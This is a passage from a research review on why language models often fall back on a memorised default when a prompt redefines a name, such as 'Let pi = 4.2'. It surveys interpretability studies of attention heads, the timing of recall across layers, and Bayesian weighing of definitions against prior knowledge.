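Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the definition works equally well for every name, with F = 9, and that D = 1 + 2 log₁₀ n, where n is the number of times training paired the name with its value.

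| Name in the definition | Pairings in training | F | D | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | none | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| An obscure constant | 100 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| A well-known constant | 10,000 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Pi | 1,000,000 | 9 | 13 | −4 |

The model fetches the new value correctly in every row, but for pi it still reverts to the default, which is about 55 times as likely as the stipulated value. Either multiplying F by 1.5 or cutting D by a third would correct the answer.

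A real model is only roughly additive, since later layers depend on the output of earlier ones and the model rescales the final vector. But the sum is accurate enough for researchers to estimate how much each attention head contributes to either answer, and then to strengthen or weaken individual heads.

### Turning heads up and down

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts that state a wrong capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the country's capital. Combining every country with every wrong capital gave 62,992 prompts. They worked mainly with the Pythia models, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each name occurs in it. The more often a country occurred, the more often the model answered with its real capital, as the view predicts. The preference for the real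 capital also grew with model size, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested.

To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues converted each head's output into logits and took the difference between the two cities' logits. In Pythia-1.4b, head 7 of layer 15 consistently favoured the memorised capital. The unmodified model gave the memorised capital for 43% of prompts and the city from the prompt for 26%. When they multiplied the head's values by −0.7, the figures became 4% and 86%, and the country's frequency no longer made a difference. Amplifying a head that favoured the prompt's city had a much smaller effect, and frequency still made a difference.

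This is good evidence that the advantage of frequent facts works through a recall mechanism. But a negative multiplier reverses the head's output instead of just removing it, so the head now makes Warsaw less likely. The head also specializes in geography, and the same adjustment failed on a broader set of facts, where it reduced both kinds of answer. The frequency of the default doesn't explain all of the data either. Models were also less likely to adopt a city from the prompt if that city was common in the training text. By analogy, 2.718 might be harder to establish as a new value for pi than 4.2, because it already belongs to another constant.

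Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed heads instead of reversing them. They measured each head's effect by patching only its path to the output, which excludes the influence of other heads. Across eight models, pruning the heads that favoured the prompt raised the average share of answers based on memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning the heads that favoured memory raised the share based on the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

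Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the statement "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital of France. In cases where the model answered "Paris", they blocked the last position's attention to single words. Blocking "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, but blocking "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely. The false statement was therefore helping to supply the stored answer it should have replaced. "Let pi = 4.2" likewise adds another "pi" from which the model can recall the default.

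When the prompt contained the true statement as well as the false one, GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, copying the word from the prompt instead of recalling it. This makes it more plausible that mentioning the usual value inside a definition helps the default return.

### Default answers from a weakened rival

Ortu and colleagues used prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They chose 10,000 facts that the model completed correctly when nothing contradicted them, so a stored answer was always available. GPT-2 small still favored the new answer in 96% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B in about 70%. A default that the model reliably recalls can therefore lose most of the time, at least when the prompt repeats the wording of the redefinition just before the answer.

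Two of GPT-2's 144 heads accounted for about 70% of the total push towards the stored answer. They mostly attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than attending to "iPhone" and promoting "Apple" as one would expect. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the stored answer won in half the cases, up from 4%. Removing the two heads cut its share from 4.13% to 0.65%. Three heads in Pythia had a similar role, and multiplying their attention in the same way raised the stored answer's share from 30% to half.

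McDougall and colleagues (2023) had already identified the same two heads as suppressors of copying in general. If the heads do suppress copying in general, they should weaken the fetched value for every name, including x. As with a weakened lookup, only names with a default would revert. In the table above, a loss of 3 points would take the well-known constant from 0 to −3, although its default is no stronger than before. That failure would look exactly like one caused by an excessively strong stored value, but it would have happened because the new value lost strength after the model found it.

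### Heads that carry both values

The division into memory heads and context heads has not held up well in newer models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues on GPT-2 and Pythia, but found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) describes a "superposition", in which the same component contributes both stored and contextual information. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), *Taming Knowledge Conflicts* also found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

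The same attention head can act as a context head in one case and a memory head in another because it adds up information from several positions in proportion to its attention weights. Suppose a head reads both the name and the new value, and a full weight of 1 on either would push the corresponding answer by 10 points. With a weight of 0.5 on the value and 0.3 on the name, the head adds 2 to the new value's margin over the default and counts as a context head. With weights of 0.35 and 0.45, it subtracts 1 and counts as a memory head. Doubling the head's output strengthens whichever answer has the larger weight. The two influences still compete by addition, but removing a fixed set of heads can't be expected to stop the default from returning. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* therefore proposes a method that runs the model twice to separate the two influences before steering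 it.

A value can also keep its influence without any support from the weights. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) uses texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", in which both days come from the prompt. The control text also mentions Thursday, but as the day of a dinner. Compared with this control, the withdrawn day gained 0.6 to 2.3 units of log-probability relative to the correct day in eight of nine models, a roughly 2- to 10-fold increase in its odds. Information seems to stay in a model's activations after it has been corrected. Resistance to a redefinition may therefore come partly from a general difficulty in replacing values, with strong training adding to it.

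### Giving "+" a new meaning

Arithmetic can help show whether the default comes first. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=. In these examples, "+" means "add, then add one more", so the new answer is 7 and the default is 6. All six models picked up the rule to some extent, and two were almost perfect after eight examples.

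In Gemma-2 9B, Ye and colleagues traced the extra one to a chain of attention heads. At each example's answer, some heads attend to the equals sign before it, where the model has presumably prepared the ordinary sum, and detect that the given answer differs. At the final equals sign, later heads collect this information from the examples and write the adjustment. Each head writes only part of it; for instance, one promotes the number one higher, while another suppresses the unadjusted number. Ye and colleagues also added the combined output of nine such heads to prompts like "2=2, 3=", which contain no sum, and this had the effect of adding one.

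The model scored 86% on the altered sums after sixteen examples. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six of the later heads with outputs from a prompt that contained ordinary sums. Accuracy fell to zero because the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed little.

This fits the idea that the model computes 6 first and then corrects it to 7, which Ye and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. Their replacement shows that the ordinary sum remains when the correction is removed, but not at which layer the 6 was present in the unmodified run. They cite related work by Halawi and colleagues (2023), who found that models given examples with wrong labels favoured the right label in early layers and switched to the wrong one in late layers.

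The same heads take part in base-8 addition, where a model has to learn from examples that 13+35 is 50 and 25+16 is 43, rather than the ordinary 48 and 41. When both digits of the ordinary sum had to change, as in the first example, Gemma left both unchanged 68% of the time and made the full correction only 16% of the time. When only the last digit had to change, it kept the ordinary sum 83% of the time. These are reversions, but Ye and colleagues attribute them to the model's failure to learn when the adjustment applies. If so, the default persisted because the model didn't produce a proper alternative, not because the default was stronger than one.

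A redefined constant would need a different kind of correction. The model can reach 7 by adding one to the 6 it already has, but the ordinary answer, 12.57, is little help in finding 16.8. The model would have to replace the usual constant with the new one before multiplying by 4, or carry out both multiplications and let the results compete.

### The override gap

Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, make the most explicit case for the view that strength decides. They study a system in which a second network reads a document and produces an adapter, a small addition to the main model's weights. The model then answers questions without seeing the document. If the document says that the capital of the UK has moved to Birmingham, the new answer should win when

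push from the adapter > lead of the old answer in the original model

Cheng and colleagues argue that the adapter's push doesn't depend on how well the model knows the old fact, because the second network was trained only on documents that contradicted nothing. But the old answer's lead should grow with the logarithm of the fact's frequency, as D does in the table above.

The test covered 194 questions, sorted by the probability that the original model gave to the old answer. With Gemma-2B, the new answer appeared in 68% of cases in the quarter where the old answer was least probable and in 16% in the quarter where it was most probable. On questions that contradict the best-known facts, such as the formula for water, the unmodified adapter succeeded 46.4% of the time. Multiplying the adapter by 1.75 in its most active quarter of layers raised this to 60.9%, and multiplying it by 3 raised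 the rate to 76.8%. Multiplication adds no information about the new answer, so the adapter must already have held that answer, but too weakly.

The support is weaker in Mistral-7B, where the success rate stayed between 55% and 59% over most of the range and fell to 19% only for the sixteen questions with the strongest old answers. Cheng and colleagues also report that their inequality predicted the winner for all 194 questions in Gemma-2B, but this doesn't test the view. They calculate the adapter's push by subtracting the original logits from the new ones, so the inequality only states that the new answer has the higher logit.

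These results do clarify what "strong" should mean. The probability of the answer given the question predicted success much better than the general frequency of the answer word, which was a poor predictor. This fits the case of pi, since 3.14159 is rare in most text but very likely after "the value of pi is". If the same holds for definitions in prompts, interference should grow with the strength of the old association. A regression on results like Wang's can test this.

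An adapter changes the weights, whereas a redefinition exists only in activations. Cheng and colleagues also tested putting the documents in the prompt. Gemma-2B then gave the new answer for 71.9% of the questions about the least established facts and 63.8% of those about the best established, a much smaller drop than with the adapter. On the 130 questions about moderately and very well-known facts, an instruction to trust the document over prior knowledge raised accuracy from 63.8% to 99.2%. Mistral-7B reached 98.3% on a smaller set without that instruction.

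A one-sentence instruction was enough to override facts as familiar as the formula for water. The additive picture is consistent with this if the instruction increases F by making the model attend more to the document. But no default in this set was too strong in itself, because whether the model returned the default depended on how the prompt presented the new information.

### From contradicted facts to definitions

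Nearly all of this evidence comes from prompts that contradict facts. "The capital of Poland is London" is false, and a model that answers "Warsaw" may be doing what its users want. But "Let pi = 4.2" stipulates a value, so using the usual value to answer "What is pi times 4?" is a mistake. Even the prompts of Ortu and colleagues, which begin with "Redefine", then make a false claim about who developed the iPhone. How often models give the stored answer in these studies is therefore weak evidence of how often they will revert on definitions. *Task Matters*, by Sun, Bai and Dredze, raises a similar concern about the field, which has mostly studied questions about a passage, although tasks differ in how much they should rely on the supplied text.

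Computer code comes closer to a definition, because code determines what a function does much as a definition determines what a name means. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote short Python functions whose names or comments conflict with the code, such as a comment about even numbers above code that selects odd ones. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often predicted the output suggested by the names or comments. Patching showed the difference first at the changed words or code, then at a few tokens in between, and in late layers at the end of the prompt. This route resembles the one for facts, although here the prompt contains the misleading meaning in plain English.

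Recall of a default from a written name should carry over best, because the early layers process "pi" before they have information about how the sentence will use it. Additive competition should carry over too, since it follows from the way a transformer builds its output. It is much less certain that the correct value takes part in that competition. *MWE-ECL* (2026) compares retrieval with override on the same items and concludes that context a model can recover does not always override its default reading of a phrase. This looks like a retrieved value losing to a stronger one, but a model that can repeat a definition on request may not have moved it to the position where it is needed to answer a different question.

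The circle question strengthens this doubt. In the studies of facts, the prompt repeats the name of the country or product just before the answer, and the heads they describe read from that name or from the value beside its earlier mention. The circle question doesn't mention pi, and a model may have learned to multiply by 3.14159 when asked for a circle's area, without any step that looks up a new value for pi earlier in the prompt. The 4.2 would then never reach the calculation, and the model would use 3.14159 even if that default were weak.

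## The view that the new value does not arrive where it is needed

The 4.2 might not reach the layers that do the multiplication. The model might never look up the new value, or it might look it up after those layers have run. It might also carry the value forward in a form those layers can't use.

Such failures can explain reversion only if models can represent a new meaning for a familiar word and still fail to use it. There is good evidence for both, although most of it comes from tasks that only resemble redefinition.

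### New maps for familiar words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed everyday words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on the points of a grid. They generated a random walk, moving repeatedly from one word to a neighbouring one, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list of words without mentioning the grid. They counted a next-word prediction as right if the predicted word was a neighbour of the word before it.

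Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. After a long enough walk, the plot looked like the grid. In another version, where the words formed a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, as they were on the ring. The ordinary meanings therefore had more influence in early layers, and the new arrangement had more in later ones.

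To measure the change, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A(i, j) × ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here h(i) is the average activation of word i, and A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It fell as the walk grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb quickly. The model had therefore formed the map slightly before it could make good predictions. If the model had only repeated pairs it had already seen, its accuracy would have followed a different curve.

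The days of the week are a harder case because the model learns a strong order for them in training. When Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new ring, the ordinary week still occupied the two main directions of variation, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the ordinary week at first, then switched to the new order after enough examples. An old meaning can therefore remain the most prominent structure in the activations without determining the answer.

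The new map also had some effect on the output. On a ring of unrelated words, Park and colleagues moved a word's activation to another word's place along the first three directions. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new place 77% of the time, compared with 20% without the intervention. They think this partly explains the model's predictions.

### Represented but unused

Continuing the walk is the same task that produced the map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use the map for anything else. They call a representation inert in a given context if researchers can detect it there but it plays no causal role in the response.

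They tested three Gemma-3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-13B. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and several formatting tokens separated it from the prediction. The models reliably gave a valid next word in the first condition but struggled in the second. The maps were about equally good in both, so the short interruption had made them hard to use.

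The second experiment added a rule. After the walk, the prompt gave up to ten examples that paired each word with the one two rows below it, then asked for the partner of a new word. On a grid of 16 words, the models reached only about 40% accuracy. They did no better when the partner was one row below instead of two, although picking a random neighbour from the walk would then score 33%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' activations reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk.

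Models that write out their reasoning before answering had a similar problem. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 did better than the open models when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt supplied the coordinates.

The success with coordinates limits what this work implies about pi. "Let pi = 4.2" states the value outright, much as the list of coordinates does, so the model doesn't have to infer it from hundreds of examples. But the experiments show that finding information in a model's activations doesn't establish that a later task can use it. Even if a researcher could read 4.2 from the activations at the definition, the calculation might not be able to use it.

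### Running out of layers

According to the timing argument, a model might have information but fail to use it because it arrives too late. A model runs its layers once for each token it produces, always in the same order. If a value reaches the last position at layer 25, but only layers 15 to 20 can calculate with it, those layers have already run.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, developed this argument for questions that combine two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must get from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They located each step by copying activations into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the activations represent. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, on questions the model answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable at the last token of its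 description (here, "the performer of Imagine") at about layer 9 on average, and the final answer at the last token of the prompt between layers 13 and 14. On questions the model got wrong, although it could answer each half separately, the averages were about layers 12 and 17.

Biran and colleagues conclude that once the model has found the bridge entity, the remaining layers may lack the second fact. To test this, they used *back-patching*: they copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and let the model continue from there, so that the earlier layers could use information that had first appeared later. Across six models, this corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers.

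Those figures are generous, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and trying many pairs makes a chance success more likely. The delay also doesn't appear in every model. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes.

In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) added controls and a task much closer to redefinition. In one prompt, they told Gemma-2-9B to forget everything it knew about geography because Egypt's capital had just changed its name from Cairo to Beirut. The model then had to answer correctly both whether the capital's name is Beirut and whether it is Cairo. Its accuracy was near its maximum when the prompt contained nothing else, but fell to 49% when one irrelevant sentence came before the announcement. Guessing would give 25%.

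Lepori and colleagues explain this as a race between two processes. One updates the activation at "Egypt" with the announcement, while the other carries information from "Egypt" to the end of the question. If the second process reads the activation too soon, it gets the old capital. They illustrate the gradual update with ambiguous words. When a prompt used "spring" to mean a source of water, the model's own description of the activation changed from a software framework at layer 0 to the season at layer 6 and the water source at layer 8.

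Several tests suggested that the model has to take in the new value by about halfway through its layers. Blocking attention to the announcement reduced accuracy only when done in the first half of the layers, and the eventual answer became readable at around layer 20. Back-patching the word in question improved accuracy, while random noise helped far less, even with many attempts per question. The improvement was similar when Lepori and colleagues held the inserted activation fixed through the intermediate layers to prevent further processing. This suggests that the benefit came from having the updated word available early. However, they chose the best layers separately for each question, and in their layer-by-layer results for ambiguous words, no single pair of layers produced the full gain.

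Later work has challenged the idea that models always work through the steps in order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the expected order, in which strong evidence for the bridge entity appears by layer 5 and the final answer rises only afterwards. But in *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that combine up to four facts. For four-fact questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. They saw no such reversal with two facts. They propose that early layers recall many related items at once and that later attention selects among them.

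If that is right, the words "area of a circle of radius 2" could bring up 12.57 directly, since this is a common exercise, and the model might never retrieve a value of pi. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a model on new facts makes the bridge entity arrive late, so the delay may come partly from training and not only from the number of layers.

### The circle question, layer by layer

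The timing argument specifically explains how "Let pi = 4.2. What is the area of a circle of radius 2?" could produce 12.57. The table compares two runs of an imaginary 32-layer model. The layer numbers are invented, and the processes would overlap in a real model.

| Layers | If 4.2 arrives in time | If 4.2 arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | The activations at the definition pair 4.2 with pi | The same |
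| 7–10 | The question brings up the formula, which calls for pi | The formula is still incomplete |
| 11–14 | Attention brings 4.2 to the last position | The question brings up the formula, with the usual pi |
| 15–20 | The model multiplies 4.2 by 4 | The model multiplies 3.14159 by 4 |
| 21–25 | 16.8 gains support | Attention brings 4.2 to the last position |
| 26–32 | The model settles on 16.8 | The model settles on 12.57 |

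In the late run, the definition is intact and the lookup succeeds. The value 4.2 is present at the last position at layer 25, but it arrives there only after the multiplication.

Back-patching should help in this case. A researcher could copy the last position's activation from layer 25 into layer 14, so that layers 15 to 20 would run with 4.2 present. The logit of 16.8 should then rise relative to that of 12.57, but might not overtake it, because the copied activation would also contain the 12.57 already calculated.

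A more convincing test would insert the late activation from a prompt that sets pi to 5.1 into the run with 4.2. If the model then calculates with the inserted value, its answer should move towards 20.4, a shift that a random disturbance would be unlikely to cause. The researcher should also choose the two layers on one set of prompts and test them on another, to avoid the generous counting in *Hopping Too Late*.

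If the model never fetched 4.2, back-patching should do nothing, because no activation at the last position would contain the new value. Inserting an activation from a run on "What is pi times 4?" might still help if the model fetched 4.2 in that run.

### Looking up a word that isn't there

The model uses some of its layers to work out that the circle question needs pi, which makes a late lookup of the new value more likely. But models can look up a value without a matching word.

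The NoLiMa test measures this ability. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), a long text contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with Dresden. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses the same test to find attention heads that do this kind of lookup in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

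The circle question may allow a similar connection. The activation at "pi" in the definition probably contains information about circles, because early layers add a word's usual associations. The model could therefore attend from "area of a circle" to "pi = 4.2" even though the question never mentions pi. If so, the same associations that favour the default would also help the model retrieve the new value.

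Goworek and Dubossarsky tested redefinition directly. They gave a model the instruction "letter means mouse", followed by the beginning of a sentence, "The cat chased the tiny gray". The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, while that of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%, averaged over 870 word pairs. Neither word appears in the sentence, so the model must have reached the idea of a mouse from the context and then applied the definition. Mentioning "letter" in the instruction could explain some of its increase, but not why "mouse" became less likely.

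This task is easier than the circle question in one respect, because the redefined word is itself the answer and can determine the output even if it arrives in the last few layers. A new value of pi has to arrive earlier, while enough layers remain to multiply by it. A model could therefore pass every test of lookup without a matching word and still fail on circles.

### Old values in the prompt

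A new value can also fail to arrive because attention retrieves an older one. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this by repeatedly updating the values of 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", within a prompt. They gave each category between 3 and 400 successive values and mixed the updates to different categories together. The model then had to state the latest value of each.

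Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. The first errors were mostly values from just before the last update. With more updates, models returned much older values, and eventually many that had never appeared in the prompt. Length alone can't explain the decline, because accuracy also fell when the prompt always contained all 46 categories and only the number in the question changed. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy went from nearly 100% when asked about two categories to below 5% when asked about all 46. Telling the models to disregard earlier values helped only a little. Larger models resisted the interference better, but a longer context window made no significant difference.

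*Learning to Forget* (2026) connects this task to the attention formula. Every update of a category leaves an entry that matches the question, and attention divides its weight among all of them. Suppose the latest of *n* entries has a matching score 3 units above each of the others. Its share of the weight is then

share = e³ / (e³ + n − 1)

The latest value gets about 91% of the attention weight after 3 updates, 50% after 21 and 5% after 400. The advantage of 3 is an invented figure, and a real model combines many heads, but the formula shows how a model could lose the latest value without any interference from its learned parameters.

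Recall also depends on the order in which values appear. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that old values disrupted the recall of new ones more than new values disrupted the recall of old ones in all 39 models tested. The standardised difference was large, at 1.73. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

The default value of pi differs from an old value in the prompt because it comes from the weights, so it has no position that attention can ignore or an author can delete. Repeated updates also can't explain why a single definition fails. A prompt that defines pi once contains no outdated value, and most of the models that Wang and Sun tested were still accurate after three updates.

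The two problems could occur together in a long document. If a prompt sets pi to 5 and later changes it to 4.2, an answer of 20 to "What is pi times 4?" would mean that the model used the outdated definition, while 12.57 would mean that it reverted to the usual value.

### Evidence from redefined names

The renamed-capitals experiment provides the best direct evidence here for the timing argument. The prompt replaces a familiar fact, the model often still gives the old answer, and supplying the updated activation earlier improves accuracy. But the question repeats the country's name, and the model only has to answer yes or no.

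Wang patched activations in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using redefinitions such as "small means big". The patched activations came from runs in which a bland word was given the same new meaning. Copying them at three positions (the defined word, its new meaning in the definition, and the word in the question) restored 92% to 106% of the lost margin. Copying them at only the first and third positions restored 59% to 89%.

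This result counts against the simplest version of the view, in which the definition is intact and the value gets lost later. The word "big" was the same token in both runs, so its activation could differ only because of the words before it. Some of the damage was therefore already present at the definition, before the model had to move the new meaning to a later position. Wang's questions also repeated the defined word and required no calculation, so the value had few opportunities to arrive late.

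The evidence that models leave new meanings unused comes from experiments on random walks, and the layer-by-layer account of a two-step calculation comes from experiments on ordinary facts. None of these experiments traced how a model uses a redefined number in a multiplication, which is the step where it would have to fail on the circle question if the timing argument is right.

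## The view that a definition is weighed as evidence and not obeyed as a rule

Even if 4.2 reaches the calculation in time, the model may give it only partial weight. A teacher who writes "Let pi = 4.2" means it as a rule for the whole exercise, but for a model trained to predict text, it is one clue among several about what comes next. Writers sometimes define a term and then slip back into its ordinary sense, quote definitions they reject, make typing errors, or move on from an exercise without saying so. A model that always kept to the last definition would predict such texts badly, so training should teach it to estimate whether the writer will keep using the new value, and to revise that estimate as the text continues.

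Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of this argument in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A model can better predict the next word of a long document if it infers a hidden property that the whole document shares. They argue that a model uses the same ability when it works out a task from a few examples in a prompt, and prove that this can happen in a simplified setting. Their argument concerns examples, but it extends naturally to definitions.

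### One sentence after a redefinition

The most direct evidence comes from the study by Goworek and Dubossarsky, in which the instruction "letter means mouse" made "letter" the favoured ending of "The cat chased the tiny gray". They used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 30 common words, which make 870 ordered pairs. In the main part of the study, they inserted a sentence between the redefinition and the sentence to complete, without telling the model that the two were connected. The inserted sentence used one word of the pair, either in its usual context or in a context where the other word belongs.

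The table shows the four possible relations for "letter means mouse", with shortened examples. The changes are in percentage points, relative to the redefinition alone. They come from a smaller test on 56 pairs, in which the redefinition applied "for the rest of this conversation".

| Relation | Inserted sentence | What it suggests | Change in "letter" | Change in "mouse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | The letter eats crumbs. | "Letter" means mouse | +15 | 0 |
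| Compatible | She posted the letter. | "Letter" keeps its usual meaning | +5 | +2 |
| Competing | The mouse eats crumbs. | A mouse is still called "mouse" | −28 | +34 |
| Contradicting | She posted the mouse. | "Mouse" means letter | −36 | +50 |

Competing and contradicting sentences also reversed the model's preference in the full set of 870 pairs, where the instruction applied to "the following sentences". Reinforcing sentences had little effect in this set, and compatible ones made the stipulated word less likely without making the ordinary word more likely.

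Goworek and Dubossarsky attribute the reversals to what each inserted sentence implies about the words. A competing sentence shows that the animal still has its old name, which is evidence against calling it a "letter". A contradicting sentence implies the opposite redefinition. A compatible sentence leaves "letter" with two meanings, which weakens its association with mice but gives no reason to prefer "mouse". Without a redefinition, the inserted sentences had little effect. For example, "The letter eats crumbs" made "mouse" about 5 points more likely and hardly changed the likelihood of "letter".

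This explanation has some gaps. "Letter means mouse" and "mouse means letter" can both hold if the two words have swapped meanings, so a contradicting sentence doesn't logically require the model to give up the redefinition. Alternatively, the model may just have favoured the word it read most recently, since both sentences that caused reversals contain "mouse" and both of the others contain "letter". Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of priming. It wouldn't explain why compatible sentences made "letter" less likely in the full set, but it could account for much of the rest.

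The task also differs slightly from the instruction, because the prompt told the model how to interpret a word and the test measured which word it produced. Someone who agrees to read "letter" as "mouse" could still write "mouse" when describing a cat's prey. The 870 pairs also aren't independent, since they reuse the same 30 words and have only one sentence to complete for each word. Goworek and Dubossarsky didn't examine the activations, so the study shows that later text can undo a definition in this model but not how.

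### Definitions in log-odds

Bayes' rule makes the idea of weighing exact. Let S be the hypothesis that the text uses the stipulated value and D the hypothesis that it uses the default. Then

log [P(S | text) / P(D | text)] = log [P(S) / P(D)] + log [P(text | S) / P(text | D)]

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, which reflect how often the name generally has each value. The second measures how much better S predicts the text than D does. If the text has several parts, each adds its own term, conditioned on the parts before it.

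Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default value (D) starts out 1,000 times as likely as the stipulated value (S), so the prior log-odds for S are −6.9. The words "Let pi = 4.2" are 20,000 times as likely in a text that goes on to use 4.2 as in one that doesn't, so they add 9.9. The total is now 3.0, which makes S about 20 times as likely as D. The next sentence reads "A wheel one metre across rolls about 3.14 metres in a full turn." If that sentence is 400 times as likely under D as under S, it subtracts 6.0. The total falls to −3.0, which makes D about 20 times as likely as S.

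A reader who treated the definition as a rule would ignore the wheel, or object to it. In the formula, a definition acts as a rule if it could never occur in a text that goes on to use the default. Its term would then be infinite, and no later sentence could outweigh it. Bayesian reasoning therefore makes definitions weak evidence only if the model has learned that writers sometimes abandon them.

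The formula may also explain why an inserted sentence had so little effect on its own. If a clue multiplies the odds of S by 20, it raises them from 1:1,000 to 1:50, which is a probability of only about 2%. When a definition has already made the odds even, the same clue raises the probability from 50% to 95%. Goworek and Dubossarsky reported their results as probabilities, which makes shifts near zero hard to see.

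Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether such terms really add up. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of an unusual way of answering. At the same time they *steered* the model, which means that they added a vector to its activations to push it towards or away from that behaviour. They fitted the results with

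log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the prior log-odds, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the added vector. The constants γ and a set how much the examples and steering count, and α makes each further example count for less. If b is −6, γ is 2 and α is 0.5, the examples contribute 2√N, and the model changes its behaviour after nine of them. A vector that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces that number to four. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average probabilities. One task came close to redefinition because its examples permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", so the model had to learn new meanings for them. The results on that task were similar.

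### Instructions against examples

A definition is usually an explicit instruction, and models might give instructions more weight than other text. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how long models keep following an instruction when the rest of the conversation contradicts it. In one condition, they told 13 models to answer every question with "USA", then added up to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant had answered "EU". In fixed-answer conditions like this one, only six of the models still followed the instruction more than half the time after three contrary turns.

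Whether the models followed an instruction also depended on its content. Averaged over all models and conversation lengths, they followed an instruction to reply "The earth is round" in 33% of cases and one to reply "The earth is flat" in 23%. Adding a prior to the evidence in the conversation would produce this difference, since an instruction that fits the model's prior needs less support. In Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between instructions that agreed with its training and those that didn't was 81 percentage points.

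Llama 3.3 70B is the exception, because it treated instructions nearly as rules. It followed the fixed-answer instructions 95% of the time even after 50 contrary turns, and whether they agreed with its training made almost no difference. A model that learns to predict text therefore doesn't have to treat instructions as mere evidence, and the later training that turns it into an assistant may be able to make them binding. Camassa and Shiller could not explain why the Llama models stood out.

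### Partial response to a supplied scale

If a model weighs two values, it might also settle on a number between them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a graded measure of this in models that answer questions about video. A single camera can't distinguish a small scene nearby from a large one far away, so each question about size or speed supplied a real measurement, such as the diameter of a ball. If every supplied measurement is ten times as large, the same video is still possible, and the correct answer is ten times as large too.

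Tan and colleagues multiplied the measurements by factors from 0.01 to 100 and plotted the logarithm of the answer against the logarithm of the factor. The slope is 1 if the model fully uses the supplied scale and 0 if it ignores the scale. The median slopes of eight models were between 0.69 and 0.94. With a slope of 0.7, multiplying the measurement by 10 multiplies the answer by about five (10^0.7).

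The familiar sizes of objects seem to cause part of the shortfall. Slopes were lowest for ordinary internet footage (median 0.42) and among the highest for clips with the background removed (0.93). Two of the models also did well on simulated physics when they only had to say by what factor a result would change, so ignorance of the physics was not the main problem. But the idea of weighing doesn't fit another control, in which Tan and colleagues wrote 10 mm instead of 1 cm. The evidence was the same, yet those two models kept their answers in only 13% to 30% of cases. Some of the shortfall may come from trouble with numbers and units.

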